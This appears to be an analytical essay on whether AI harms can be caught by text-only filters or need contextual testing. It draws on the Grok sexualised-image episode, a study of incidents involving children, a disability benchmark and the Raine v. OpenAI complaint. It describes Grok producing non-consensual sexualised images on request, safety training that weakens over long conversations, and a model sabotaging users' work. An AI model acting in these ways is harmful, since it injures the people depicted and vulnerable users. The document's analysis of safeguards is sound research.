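A perfect text-only filter would score a request by its average chance of harm across contexts, weighted by how often the text comes from each context. More training can bring a filter's estimate closer to this average, but it cannot make the filter distinguish between contexts that produce the same text, because requests with the same text always get the same score.

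Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask for the same deadline email and 20 of them are fraudsters. The best possible score for every request is then 0.2 per cent. Suppose also that a scanner at the recipient's end, which can inspect the link, catches 95 per cent of the phishing emails and wrongly stops 0.1 per cent of the others.

| Rule | Phishing emails stopped (of 20) | Legitimate emails stopped (of 9,980) |
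|---|---|---|
| Text-only filter, threshold below 0.2% | 20 | 9,980 |
| Text-only filter, threshold above 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Scanner that inspects the link | 19 | about 10 |

No threshold lets the text-only filter separate the two groups. Blocking everything can still be sensible if the harm is bad enough. If letting one harmful request through is *R* times as bad as blocking one harmless request, blocking does less damage whenever

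P(harm | *x*) > 1 / (1 + *R*)

At a score of 0.2 per cent, *R* must be above 499. Few people would give up 499 legitimate emails to stop one phishing attempt, but many would give up 499 answers about virology to stop one person from building a biological weapon. The same formula therefore supports both the essay's position on email and a broad block on some biology. It also explains why refusing all nudes can be reasonable when refusing all emails is not.

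Real requests also vary more than those in the example. If 50 of the 10,000 people ask for an email in a bank's name, and 10 of the 20 fraudsters are among them, the score for those requests rises to 20 per cent, while the score for the remaining 9,950 falls to about 0.1 per cent. A threshold between the two stops half the fraudsters but also blocks 40 harmless requests, perhaps from bank staff and security trainers. A filter's effectiveness therefore depends on how much harmful and harmless uses overlap in wording, which nobody can work out from the formula.

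Although the essay's own scope excludes the rent-supplement claimant, the formula covers her too, because her message reads like those of people to whom the savings limit does apply. Unlike the fraudster, though, she has no reason to hide the missing fact, so the chatbot could ask her for it.

Asking users about their purpose is not enough, because a user with something to hide can lie. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Whether the question is dangerous depends on who asks it. Wybitul accepts the essay's premises but proposes that developers check users' identities and credentials, so that the context comes from outside the conversation.

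### Objections from O'Keefe and other readers

Two months after the essay appeared, O'Keefe replied in *Jural Networks*, a newsletter on AI and law, that people can sometimes make AI safer by working directly on the model, and that deciding when to do so takes case-by-case judgement rather than a blanket statement. The formula supports this view, since acting on the model makes sense when the text alone reveals the harm, or when a missed request would be harmful enough to justify blocking harmless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that red teaming and alignment are not useless, so the body of their essay is closer to O'Keefe's reply than its title suggests, though the two sides still disagree about where to look first.

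Readers who commented on the essay raised bias as a counterexample. One argued that developers can and should look for bias, slander and hate speech in the model, and that a model trained for a particular use already has some of its context built in. This is partly right. If a model writes weaker references for women than for men with identical records, a developer can find the fault by comparing outputs, without knowing anything about the users.

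Other biases escape that kind of check. Kroll and colleagues discuss a model that American health services used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Less has been spent on Black patients in the United States for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias but missed this problem, because the fault lay in using spending to measure illness in an unequal health system. Someone who checked only whether the model predicted costs accurately could have found nothing wrong.

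Other readers asked about a model that does something malicious without anyone asking it to. One said the essay confuses the claim that good model properties are not enough for safety with the claim that bad ones cannot be a danger. The phishing argument does not address this objection, because it depends on a user who hides their purpose, and here the danger comes from the model. The objection falls outside the essay's stated scope, but it does apply to the broader claim in the title.

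Nobody can call Leveson's valve safe without knowing the plant, but a valve that shatters at normal pressure would be dangerous in almost any plant. Similarly, if a developer finds that a model sabotages its users' work, that finding matters to every deployer, even though the damage will depend on what each one lets the model access. Kroll and colleagues therefore go too far when they reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. Their evidence that sound components can produce accidents doesn't justify ignoring unsound ones.

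### Which claims from 2024 have aged

The claim about biological weapons is the most outdated. In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about creating pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, culturing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the weapon. Wybitul cites a 2025 study by Götting and colleagues which found that leading models had more tacit knowledge than 94 per cent of expert virologists. Culturing cells depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up in a laboratory, so models can now help with at least one of the steps the essay counted as barriers.

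A model that answers questions well does not supply a laboratory or materials, and a test of its knowledge does not show that a beginner could follow its advice. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, experts still disagree substantially about how much AI adds to biological risk. The essay criticizes an early OpenAI study for measuring access to information and not the ability to obtain a laboratory and reagents. The same criticism would apply to a knowledge test.

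The essay also argued that the only way to ensure that a model never helped a bioterrorist was to have it refuse all bioengineering requests, and took this as a sign of how limited safety inside the model must be. In 2026 Anthropic came close to such a blanket refusal when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The essay was right that this would hinder legitimate users, but a major developer decided to accept that drawback, at least until it had a more precise filter.

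The essay treated a model that could automate a complex hacking attack as a future possibility, for which red teams should provide early warning. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that existing models can already mount sophisticated cyber attacks. The essay also judged that openly available models added little risk in cybersecurity, based on their use for finding software flaws automatically. That judgement therefore needs reassessing too. The essay's second recommendation would require this, since the danger a model adds depends on what it can do.

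These changes strengthen the case for broad blocks in biology and hacking, where a single missed request can now do more harm. They don't help with the fraudster's deadline email or the claimant's question about her savings, because even a more capable model can't use facts it hasn't been given.

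## The case for filters as a minimum safeguard

Someone can accept the whole argument about context and still want a filter in every deployment. On this view, a filter will not catch the benefits office's mistake, but removing the filter would expose people to harms it does catch. The position rests on three claims. Some content is harmful no matter who asks for it. For some requests, a wrong refusal does little harm compared with a wrong approval. Contextual tests also take time, and people are already using the service in the meantime.

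### Content that is harmful in itself

The case for filters is clearest for sexual images of children, because no context makes them harmless. A school, a hospital and a games company all need the same block, and no field test in any of them could justify removing it.

The category is small, and its boundary is unclear. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images from Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. A model classified 2 per cent of them, or about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud then checked these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing. A filter also has to assess how old someone looks and whether a picture is sexual, and it will make some mistakes. So even here a developer has to set a threshold, which can be very strict because someone who can't get a harmless holiday picture edited loses very little.

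### When one error costs more than the other

In a corrected footnote to *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor treat intimate images as an ordinary case of missing context, since a model can't check consent. But they say the case has "a different relative cost of false positives and false negatives".

The blocking rule used for the phishing email makes this concrete. If P is the share of similar requests that lead to harm, and *R* is again how many times worse a missed harmful request is than a wrong refusal, blocking does less damage whenever

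*R* > (1 − P) / P

For the deadline email, *R* had to exceed 499. For intimate pictures of a real person, it has to exceed only 9 if one in ten requests lacks that person's consent, and only 1 if half do.

Having to find another tool after being refused a nude of oneself is a much smaller harm than having colleagues pass round a fake one. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites research based on 75 interviews, which found that sexual image abuse causes isolation and social rupture as well as immediate distress. Few people would say that such abuse is less than nine times as bad as a wrong refusal.

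The victim may also never use the service. A field test that watches recruited users do realistic tasks could miss this person, whereas a filter protects non-users too.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers can try to enforce a ban on nudes inside the model, at least if the model is closed, meaning that people use it through the developer's service and cannot download it. Bengio and colleagues explain that people can easily remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and that the developer cannot recall it. A minimum safeguard of this kind therefore covers people who use a developer's service, but not those who have downloaded a model. This gap is serious for intimate images, where Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2024 that open models added substantial risk.

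### Deployments that nobody has tested

Many deployers will never run a contextual test, and those that do may open the service first.

Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments, and deployers face it too. Evidence about risks emerges slowly, so acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed. A filter is a fairly safe choice here because a developer can loosen it later, as Anthropic did with its biology filter. Having a person check every answer is often impractical because a chat service with millions of users produces answers too quickly.

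This ground supports filters only against harm that they can detect, which leaves out the claimant with the injury settlement.

### How much a second layer adds

Bengio and colleagues group technical safeguards into those that make the model itself safer, those that monitor and control it in use, and those that help people trace models and AI-generated material afterwards. Because each safeguard has flaws, they suggest that some harms may call for "defence in depth", in which several independent layers back each other up. They compare this to preventing infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail sometimes but together reduce infections substantially. An AI system might combine a safety-tuned model with an input filter, an output filter and a content monitor. Developers of image generators can add an earlier layer by keeping nude images out of the training data.

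The value of a second layer depends on whether it fails on the same items as the first. Take 1,000 harmful messages and two filters that each miss 10 per cent. The first filter lets 100 through. If the second filter's errors are independent of the first's, it catches 90 of those, and 10 messages, or 1 per cent, get past both. If the two filters miss exactly the same messages, the second catches none of the 100, and 10 per cent get through. Between these extremes, the combined miss rate is

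*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is the miss rate of each filter and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the two filters together miss 5.5 per cent. Filters from one developer probably do have correlated errors, because they tend to learn from the same written policy.

Two filters catch more harmful messages when their errors are independent, but they also wrongly block more harmless ones. If each filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless messages, together they block almost 2 per cent when their errors are independent, and only 1 per cent when they make the same mistakes.

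None of this helps with harm that doesn't appear in what the filters read, as with the phishing email. If a benefits chatbot takes part in 1,000 harmful exchanges a year and 600 of them look ordinary, both filters will miss those 600. If their errors are independent, they will also both miss 4 of the other 400, for a total of 604. A third filter of the same quality would reduce the total to just over 600. If the office instead phoned people before closing their claims, and the calls prevented half of the 600 hidden harms, the total would fall to 304. Once a service has two decent filters, a check that uses different information is likely to prevent more harm than a third filter.

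Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that layered defences mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. They also find limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI, and note that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Their "very effective" rating for filters therefore does not establish how well filters work on any particular service.

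### What happened when Grok's filters were weak

Grok's image tools provided something close to a natural experiment in the winter of 2025–26. xAI had introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content on the chatbot's website in August 2025. On X, people could also tag Grok's public account under someone else's photo and ask it to alter the picture, and Grok would post the result publicly. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit that also published Bouchaud's study, reports that simple requests worked, so users did not have to get round any safeguard.

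On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand for Grok's images rose sharply. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from that date, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million most likely sexualised women.

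The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a broader definition that included men, children and anyone in swimwear. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, which implies about 3 million over 11 days. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few of these images, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

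These estimates are based on how people appeared in the pictures, not on whether they had consented, so they could include a swimsuit picture that an adult requested of herself. Less is known about who asked for the images. Bouchaud used software to guess gender from the requesters' profile pictures. Only 30 per cent of the profile pictures included a face, and 83 per cent of those faces appeared male.

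X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ). Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still generated images for users without a subscription. On 14 January X announced that it had also blocked the account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok's app and website could still produce sexual content in private.

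| Measured by | Images from | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec – 1 Jan | Person in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec – 8 Jan | Sexualised man, woman or child, including swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec – 8 Jan | Sexualised woman | at least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13 – 14 Jan | Person in minimal clothing | below 10% |
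| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb – 27 Mar | Intimate image of a real person, made on explicit request | 2.94–3.05% (of conversations with an image) |

Only the two AI Forensics figures use the same measure. The share of images showing minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10 per cent just after X had shut out non-paying users, and before its block could have had much effect. Verified users, who on X are mostly paying users, made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. This shift could explain the whole fall only if about 10 per cent of verified users' earlier images had shown minimal clothing, compared with about 65 per cent of everyone else's. Such a wide gap seems unlikely, so AI Forensics is probably right to infer that X had already added some safeguards, though the public outrage may also have discouraged people from asking for such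 images.

Comparing Grok with rival chatbots gives clearer evidence. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 on 27–28 January, a drop small enough to be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or near-identical requests every time.

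Grok had relevant context in these tests. In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters told it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they told it that they would use the picture to degrade the person. The comparison with rival systems shows that refusing was possible, though it cannot separate the effect of the rivals' filters from that of their safety tuning. The reporters had presumably agreed to appear in each other's tests, so each refusal by a rival was strictly a false positive, but no one seems to have lost anything by it.

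Other checks in January gave mixed results. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that Grok refused a test request from Euronews on 20 January. A day earlier, AI Forensics had looked at 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics does not present the sample as representative, so the conversations show that gaps remained but not how many people used those gaps.

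Fontana and colleagues provide the best measurement of what remained on X after the restrictions. They analysed 50,041 public conversations in which Grok had made an image. A model flagged 2,643 of them, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of those a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image and Grok had complied. In 57 of these cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94 per cent of all the conversations. Cases appeared throughout the five weeks studied. The researchers had no comparable data from before the restrictions, so they could not measure how much the restrictions helped.

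Their figures give a rough value of *P* for the blocking rule. In 1,469 of the 1,526 cases, or 96 per cent, the user referred to the person in the picture as someone else. If none of those people had consented, blocking all such requests would be right even if letting one through were only a twenty-fifth as bad as a wrong refusal. Some of them may have consented without the user mentioning it, but even if half had, blocking would still be right as long as *R* exceeded about 1.

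The cases were also concentrated, with nine of the 839 users accounting for a fifth of the images. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reviewing an account's history is far easier than judging each request, because the reviewer has much more information. Such a review would add a layer that uses different information from the filter. Suspending those nine users early might have prevented many of their roughly 310 images, although no one could have spotted the pattern until some had appeared.

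In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found such images still on Grok's platform. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported in November that two Democratic attorneys general had since sued several of Musk's companies. If the allegation in that headline is right, the weak filtering was partly deliberate, and a minimum safeguard doesn't protect people when the company responsible for it doesn't want one.

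### When a minimum becomes a ceiling

Critics of treating filters as a minimum safeguard worry that deployers will do nothing more. A company may take passing the filter as proof that its service is safe and never test it with users. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that this view is attractive because, if safety were a property of the model, a company could know when a model was ready for release and would be liable only if the model's safety guarantees failed. This gives deployers a motive to be complacent, but it is not evidence of how many are.

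The Grok episode offers some support for the worry. According to AI Forensics, X's formal risk assessments had listed safeguards that included a check for digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Such a check is little use against an image Grok has just generated. After X announced its January restrictions, officials in Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, yet Reuters was still getting sexualised images from the chatbot at the end of the month. The British regulator Ofcom, however, welcomed the announcement but continued its investigation, and the European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January.

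The more of the harm a filter can detect, the more reassurance a pass should give. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 exchanges are harmful, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the harm that shows in the text. If all of it shows, the harmful share of the exchanges that pass is about 0.1 per cent, down from 1 per cent. If 600 of the harmful exchanges look ordinary, the share falls only to 0.64 per cent, and if all 1,000 do, it stays at 1 per cent. A deployer who knows only the filter's catch rate cannot tell which case applies. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that failing to find a risk through red teaming does not mean the risk is low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources.

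Removing filters would be a poor remedy. If a charity skips testing because it trusts its filter, removing the filter would not give it the staff or money to test, and its users would lose the protection they had. Developers would help more by listing the harms each filter covers, so that deployers could treat everything else as untested. The objection that filters discourage testing is strongest against a deployer that could afford a contextual test but skips it because it has a filter.

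Contextual tests can also create false confidence. A city might announce that the chatbot had passed even though its small test happened to include nobody with an exempt settlement.

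## Does the harm show in what a filter reads?

A filter can act only on signs of harm in the text or images it receives, so how much filters can achieve depends on how often harm leaves such signs. Supporters of filters and supporters of contextual testing disagree about how often it does.

A filter that scores one message or answer at a time has the information it needs to catch harm that is visible in a single item, such as a sexual image of a child. Other harm shows only across a long exchange. For example, a teenager may come to depend on a chatbot over several months, even though each reply, read alone, is kind and unremarkable. Some harm is not in the content at all, as with the claimant whose savings came from an injury settlement.

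A long exchange can give much stronger evidence that a user is in trouble than a single message can. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in 1,000 is in serious trouble, and that 10 per cent of that person's messages mention feeling low, compared with 2 per cent of everyone else's. One such message raises the chance that its sender is in trouble from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and few companies would interrupt 1,000 conversations to reach five people. But if 10 of someone's 100 messages mention feeling low, the chance is about 82 per cent. The true figure would be lower because real messages cluster, and one bad evening can produce ten that mention feeling low. A filter that scores each message separately cannot use this combined evidence, even though it is in the text.

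### What 1,331 incidents involving children show

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, published in October 2026, covers 1,143 incidents from the OECD's AI incident monitor, 141 from the public repository AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. An incident qualified if AI played a material part, at least one person affected was under 18, and the report was detailed enough to classify the harm and the failure. After a pilot round, two researchers classified each incident independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They assigned each incident one primary failure, the one closest to the harm.

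| Primary failure | Incidents | Share | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and governance | 779 | 59% | Breach of a setting's norms (398), breach of laws or rules (227), over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design (146) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128), invented content (47) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

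The researchers conclude that harm to children from AI is "overwhelmingly sociotechnical rather than merely model-internal". Almost three in five primary failures concern a product's design, placement or governance, which seems to favour contextual tests.

We cannot tell from the type of failure whether a filter could have detected the harm. In 2023 Snap put a chatbot called My AI into an app that many children use, and it discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers class this as a breach of the setting's norms, not a model defect. Yet the replies themselves were unsuitable and the account gave the child's age, so a filter with stricter rules for children could have blocked them. In the same year the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Amazon for keeping children's Alexa recordings after their parents had asked for deletion. No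 filter on Alexa's answers could have detected this, because the fault was in how Amazon handled the recordings.

The 779 incidents therefore probably include many that a filter could have caught, but the study does not report how many. The collection also includes a robotaxi that failed to stop for a school bus and a robot that knocked down a child in a shopping centre. A content filter has nothing to read in such cases, so they add to the number of incidents that filters would miss, but we can learn little about chatbots from them.

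#### How firm the counts are

To check their classifications, the researchers compared the two coders' independent judgements on 150 incidents. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance. It was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. A score of 0.67 means the coders disagreed about a third as often as they would have by chance. By convention, firm conclusions require at least 0.80, so the researchers treat their findings about failures as provisional.

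Agreement was lowest on distinctions between neighbouring types, such as breaches of norms and breaches of rules, or improper and malicious use. Each of these pairs falls within a single row of the table, so the four row totals are probably more reliable than the counts within each row, though the study gives no separate agreement score for the totals.

The incidents are also only those that became public, mostly through English-language news, court papers and regulators. One product can account for many of them. When a failure and a harm appear in the same report, that does not establish that the failure caused the harm, or that fixing the failure would have prevented it.

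### Where a filter could have acted

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* examines three incidents in detail. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which then spread through messaging groups. The harm was visible in each picture, so a filter on the app's output could have blocked them all without information about who was asking or why. But the app's purpose was to make nudes, so its operator had little reason to install such a filter. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards attached to their accounts would not have protected them either.

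The second incident concerns a 14-year-old who formed a months-long attachment to a persona on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and died by suicide. The researchers attribute the primary failure to over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design. They argue that a check on individual outputs cannot catch a case like this, because the relationship can end in harm without any single turn crossing a safety threshold.

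That is true of the dependence, but perhaps not of everything that followed. The researchers also list among the contributing failures that the service did not direct the boy to crisis help when there were signals of self-harm. If individual messages carried those signals, a filter that read one message at a time could have acted on them, though it would have missed the attachment that had built up over months. How much it could have done depends on the wording and timing of the messages, which the researchers do not analyse.

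In the third case, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun in 2025, and armed police handcuffed the student. A text filter would have had nothing to read. The detector works rather like a filter, and the harm came from a false positive. The researchers call the error ordinary and attribute the severity of the harm to the school's escalation procedure, which in their account had no step for a person to confirm the alarm before an armed response.

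Even so, they had to choose one primary failure and chose unreliable performance, which puts the incident in the model-behaviour row. So the failure types can mislead in both directions. Snap's chatbot counts as a deployment failure although a filter could have blocked its replies, and the school's detector counts as a model failure although the remedy was mainly up to the school.

### Sexualised images and slow harms

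Supporters of filters can draw on the same study. The most common specific harm it records is sexualisation, with 316 incidents, or nearly a quarter of the total. Another 131 incidents involve sexual exploitation, which includes distributing or selling sexual depictions of children. Together these make up a third of all the incidents.

Among those 447 incidents, the most common primary failures were breaches of norms (138), malicious use (100) and breaches of rules (78). The researchers infer that controls on misuse alone would miss most of the incidents. That is fair for measures aimed at ill-intentioned users, such as suspending their accounts, but an image filter doesn't depend on the user's motive. It can block a sexual image of a child whether a bully asked for it or a careless company left the feature on.

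Limits on image generation could therefore address many of the 316 incidents, including some that the study counts as deployment failures, but not all of them. People also make such images with downloaded models that have had their safeguards removed, and a filter on a generator cannot take back a picture that is already circulating in a school. The researchers want consent checks and upstream limits on content as a baseline for any system that can create or alter images of real people. On this point they agree with those who want filters as a minimum safeguard.

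The evidence for slow harms is thinner. Over-reliance or human-like design was the primary failure in 146 incidents, and addiction or compulsive use was the most common psychological harm, with 79. A child can use a chatbot compulsively even if neither writes anything a filter should block. The researchers expect such cases to be under-reported because dependence builds up in private and, unlike fake nudes of schoolchildren, rarely leads to an event that a newspaper or court would record.

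This under-reporting makes filters look more useful than they are. Incident records also contain few blocked items, which has the opposite effect. It is unclear which effect is larger.

### Harm that only some readers recognise

Whether harm is visible also depends on who is reading. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon of Microsoft (2026) tested how language models answer questions about disability. They held five workshops with more than 100 people with disabilities to learn what participants regard as harmful, and contributors with disabilities could veto any category they did not recognise as a real harm.

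The team then gave 175 prompts to three models, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Of the prompts, 81 were good-faith questions and 94 were adversarial, such as a request for reasons why people with visual impairments should not vote. Annotators with lived experience of disability judged the 525 answers, with two assigned to each, and a fifth person decided the 143 disagreements. They judged 23.6 per cent of the answers harmful.

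Even the good-faith questions got harmful answers 13.9 per cent of the time. In one example, a blind person wants to fry an egg, and a model tells them to check it by touching the hot pan. In another, someone who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong, and the model gives a thorough list that makes their anxiety worse.

#### Why alarming prompts were a poor guide

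How harmful a prompt looked was a poor guide to whether the answer was harmful, which makes an input filter less useful here. Annotators rated every prompt for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 between the ratings and the outcomes, so the ratings explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in whether an answer was harmful. Prompts rated 3.8 led to harmful answers 51 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for prompts with the maximum rating.

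Safety tuning may partly explain the weak correlation between blatant prompts and harmful answers. If developers have trained models to handle the most blatant prompts, those prompts will produce fewer harmful answers than milder ones. Supporters of tuning can fairly call that a success, but it leaves an input filter with little basis for identifying the other prompts that lead to harmful answers.

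Filters on the answers did no better. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1 per cent of the harmful answers and an older hate-speech classifier flagged 2 per cent, only a few answers in total. Both tools mainly detect overt problems such as abuse and hate, and the hot-pan advice contains neither. This is strong evidence against relying on these two tools for disability harms, but much weaker evidence against a filter trained on bad advice.

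The annotators found the harm by reading the prompt and the answer, which is the same text an exchange classifier receives. In the hot-pan case, the text included all the necessary details, but the standard tools lacked information about how a blind person cooks. A developer could put some of that information into a filter's policy and training examples, after first getting it from people who have it, as the workshops did.

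Some of these harms would be hard to teach any filter to detect because disabled people disagree about them. Agreement between pairs of annotators averaged 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping and fell to 0.09 for pity. A filter for physically dangerous advice looks feasible, but one for pity would have to follow some disabled people's judgments over those of others.

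The benchmark is small, some categories contain only ten prompts, and newer models have replaced the three it tested. Microsoft also makes Phi-4, which had the lowest rate of harmful answers, although the annotators did not know which model had written each answer. The annotators were judging text, and nobody observed a blind person following the advice.

### What the complaint in Raine v. OpenAI alleges

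A filter can also detect a danger without preventing the harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. The complaint says the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

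The complaint also alleges that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent messages to a human reviewer, and that it already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted text. According to the family, OpenAI never stopped a conversation with him.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court ChatGPT had not caused the teenager's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company added that he had described significant risk factors dating from several years before he used the chatbot. Both accounts of what the software did could be true, because a model can recommend help in its replies while the company lets the conversation continue.

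If the family's figures are right, a rule that paused the conversation at 90 per cent confidence would have applied 23 times, and one set at 50 per cent would have applied 181 times. Individual messages would then have contained enough information to act on. On this account, OpenAI lacked a rule for what should happen after a flag. Supporters of filters can reply that the company only needed to connect the filter to a response. Opponents can answer that the institution would still have had to choose that response and find people to carry it out. Simply blocking messages might also leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to.

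Other parts of the complaint concern information that shows only over time, such as the rise in weekly flags and the meaning of the last photograph he sent. That photograph allegedly scored 0 per cent for self-harm risk, even though months of earlier messages made clear what it meant.

The *First Amended Complaint* also cites OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o, the model he used. The model scored 100 per cent on refusing self-harm instructions in tests with single prompts, but 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns. The two tests may have differed in difficulty as well as length, so length may not explain the whole drop. But in an August 2025 post quoted in the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows.

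No court appears to have decided whether these allegations are true. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, lists Raine among a group of ChatGPT lawsuits that the state's courts now handle together. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December. One central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

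### The count that is missing

What would help most is a set of incidents that researchers have classified by whether a filter had the information to act. For each incident, they would need to answer four questions:

1. Was a filter in place, and which text or images did it receive?
2. Could a knowledgeable reader with only that material have recognised the harm from one item, from the whole exchange, or not at all?
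3. Did the software flag anything?
4. What did the company or institution do next?

The second question separates harms that a better filter could catch from harms that need a different kind of safeguard. The last two questions would separate warnings that were missed from warnings that were ignored, as the Raine complaint tries to do.

A team could start with the children's incidents, since the researchers have published their dataset and codebook. If it classified a random 300 of the 1,331 incidents and found that the harm was visible in a single item in 40 per cent of them, the figure for the whole collection would probably be within about five points of that. Getting the material would be harder. Press reports rarely reproduce a conversation in full, so the team would need court records or the companies' logs.

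The readers should also not know how each conversation ended. Someone who knows that a child died will find warning signs in almost any transcript. A fair test would mix harmful exchanges with ordinary ones from similar users and record how often readers flagged the ordinary ones. It would also need a sample of what filters had already blocked, which only the companies that run them can supply.

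## Can filters and models be given the missing context?

If filters miss harm because they lack context, developers can try to supply it. Since 2025 they have built filters that apply each customer's rules, monitors that follow a whole conversation or account, tools that estimate a user's age, and notes that carry a warning from one chat into the next. Anyone who wants to require contextual tests therefore has to show that important context is still missing despite these tools.

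### Filters that read the deployer's own rules

Most filters learn a policy during training, so changing the policy means retraining them. In October 2025 OpenAI released two filters that instead read a policy, written by whoever runs them, each time they classify something (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Anyone can download them. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, they give their reasoning with each verdict, so staff can check why something was flagged, and the smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

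Each city could write its own rule about asking where savings came from, to fit its exemptions. This partly answers the objection that one central policy cannot suit every benefits office.

Someone still has to notice that the rule is needed. Staff may know that injury settlements are exempt but not foresee that claimants will leave the settlement out of their questions. They could learn this from a field test or from claimants' complaints.

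OpenAI tested the filters by giving them several policies at once and counting a classification as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. Both filters scored higher than gpt-5-thinking, a larger general-purpose model. The test is strict because a filter that was right 90 per cent of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would pass only 59 per cent of the time. However, it measures how accurately a filter applies a policy, so a filter could score well even if the policy overlooked the exemption. TechInformed also notes that large classifiers trained on labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that the computing power and time required may rule out checking every message.

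### Monitors that follow a conversation or an account

Sometimes the missing context is elsewhere in the conversation, and the developer only has to use it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal the user's intent but typically no single message does. Astra made significant gains on all of these test sets.

Account histories can supply older context. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so the same question about a software flaw may get a full answer on one account and a refusal on another. Access to account history weakens the argument from the phishing email, because an account that has requested the same deadline email in the names of 300 companies looks quite unlike a project manager's.

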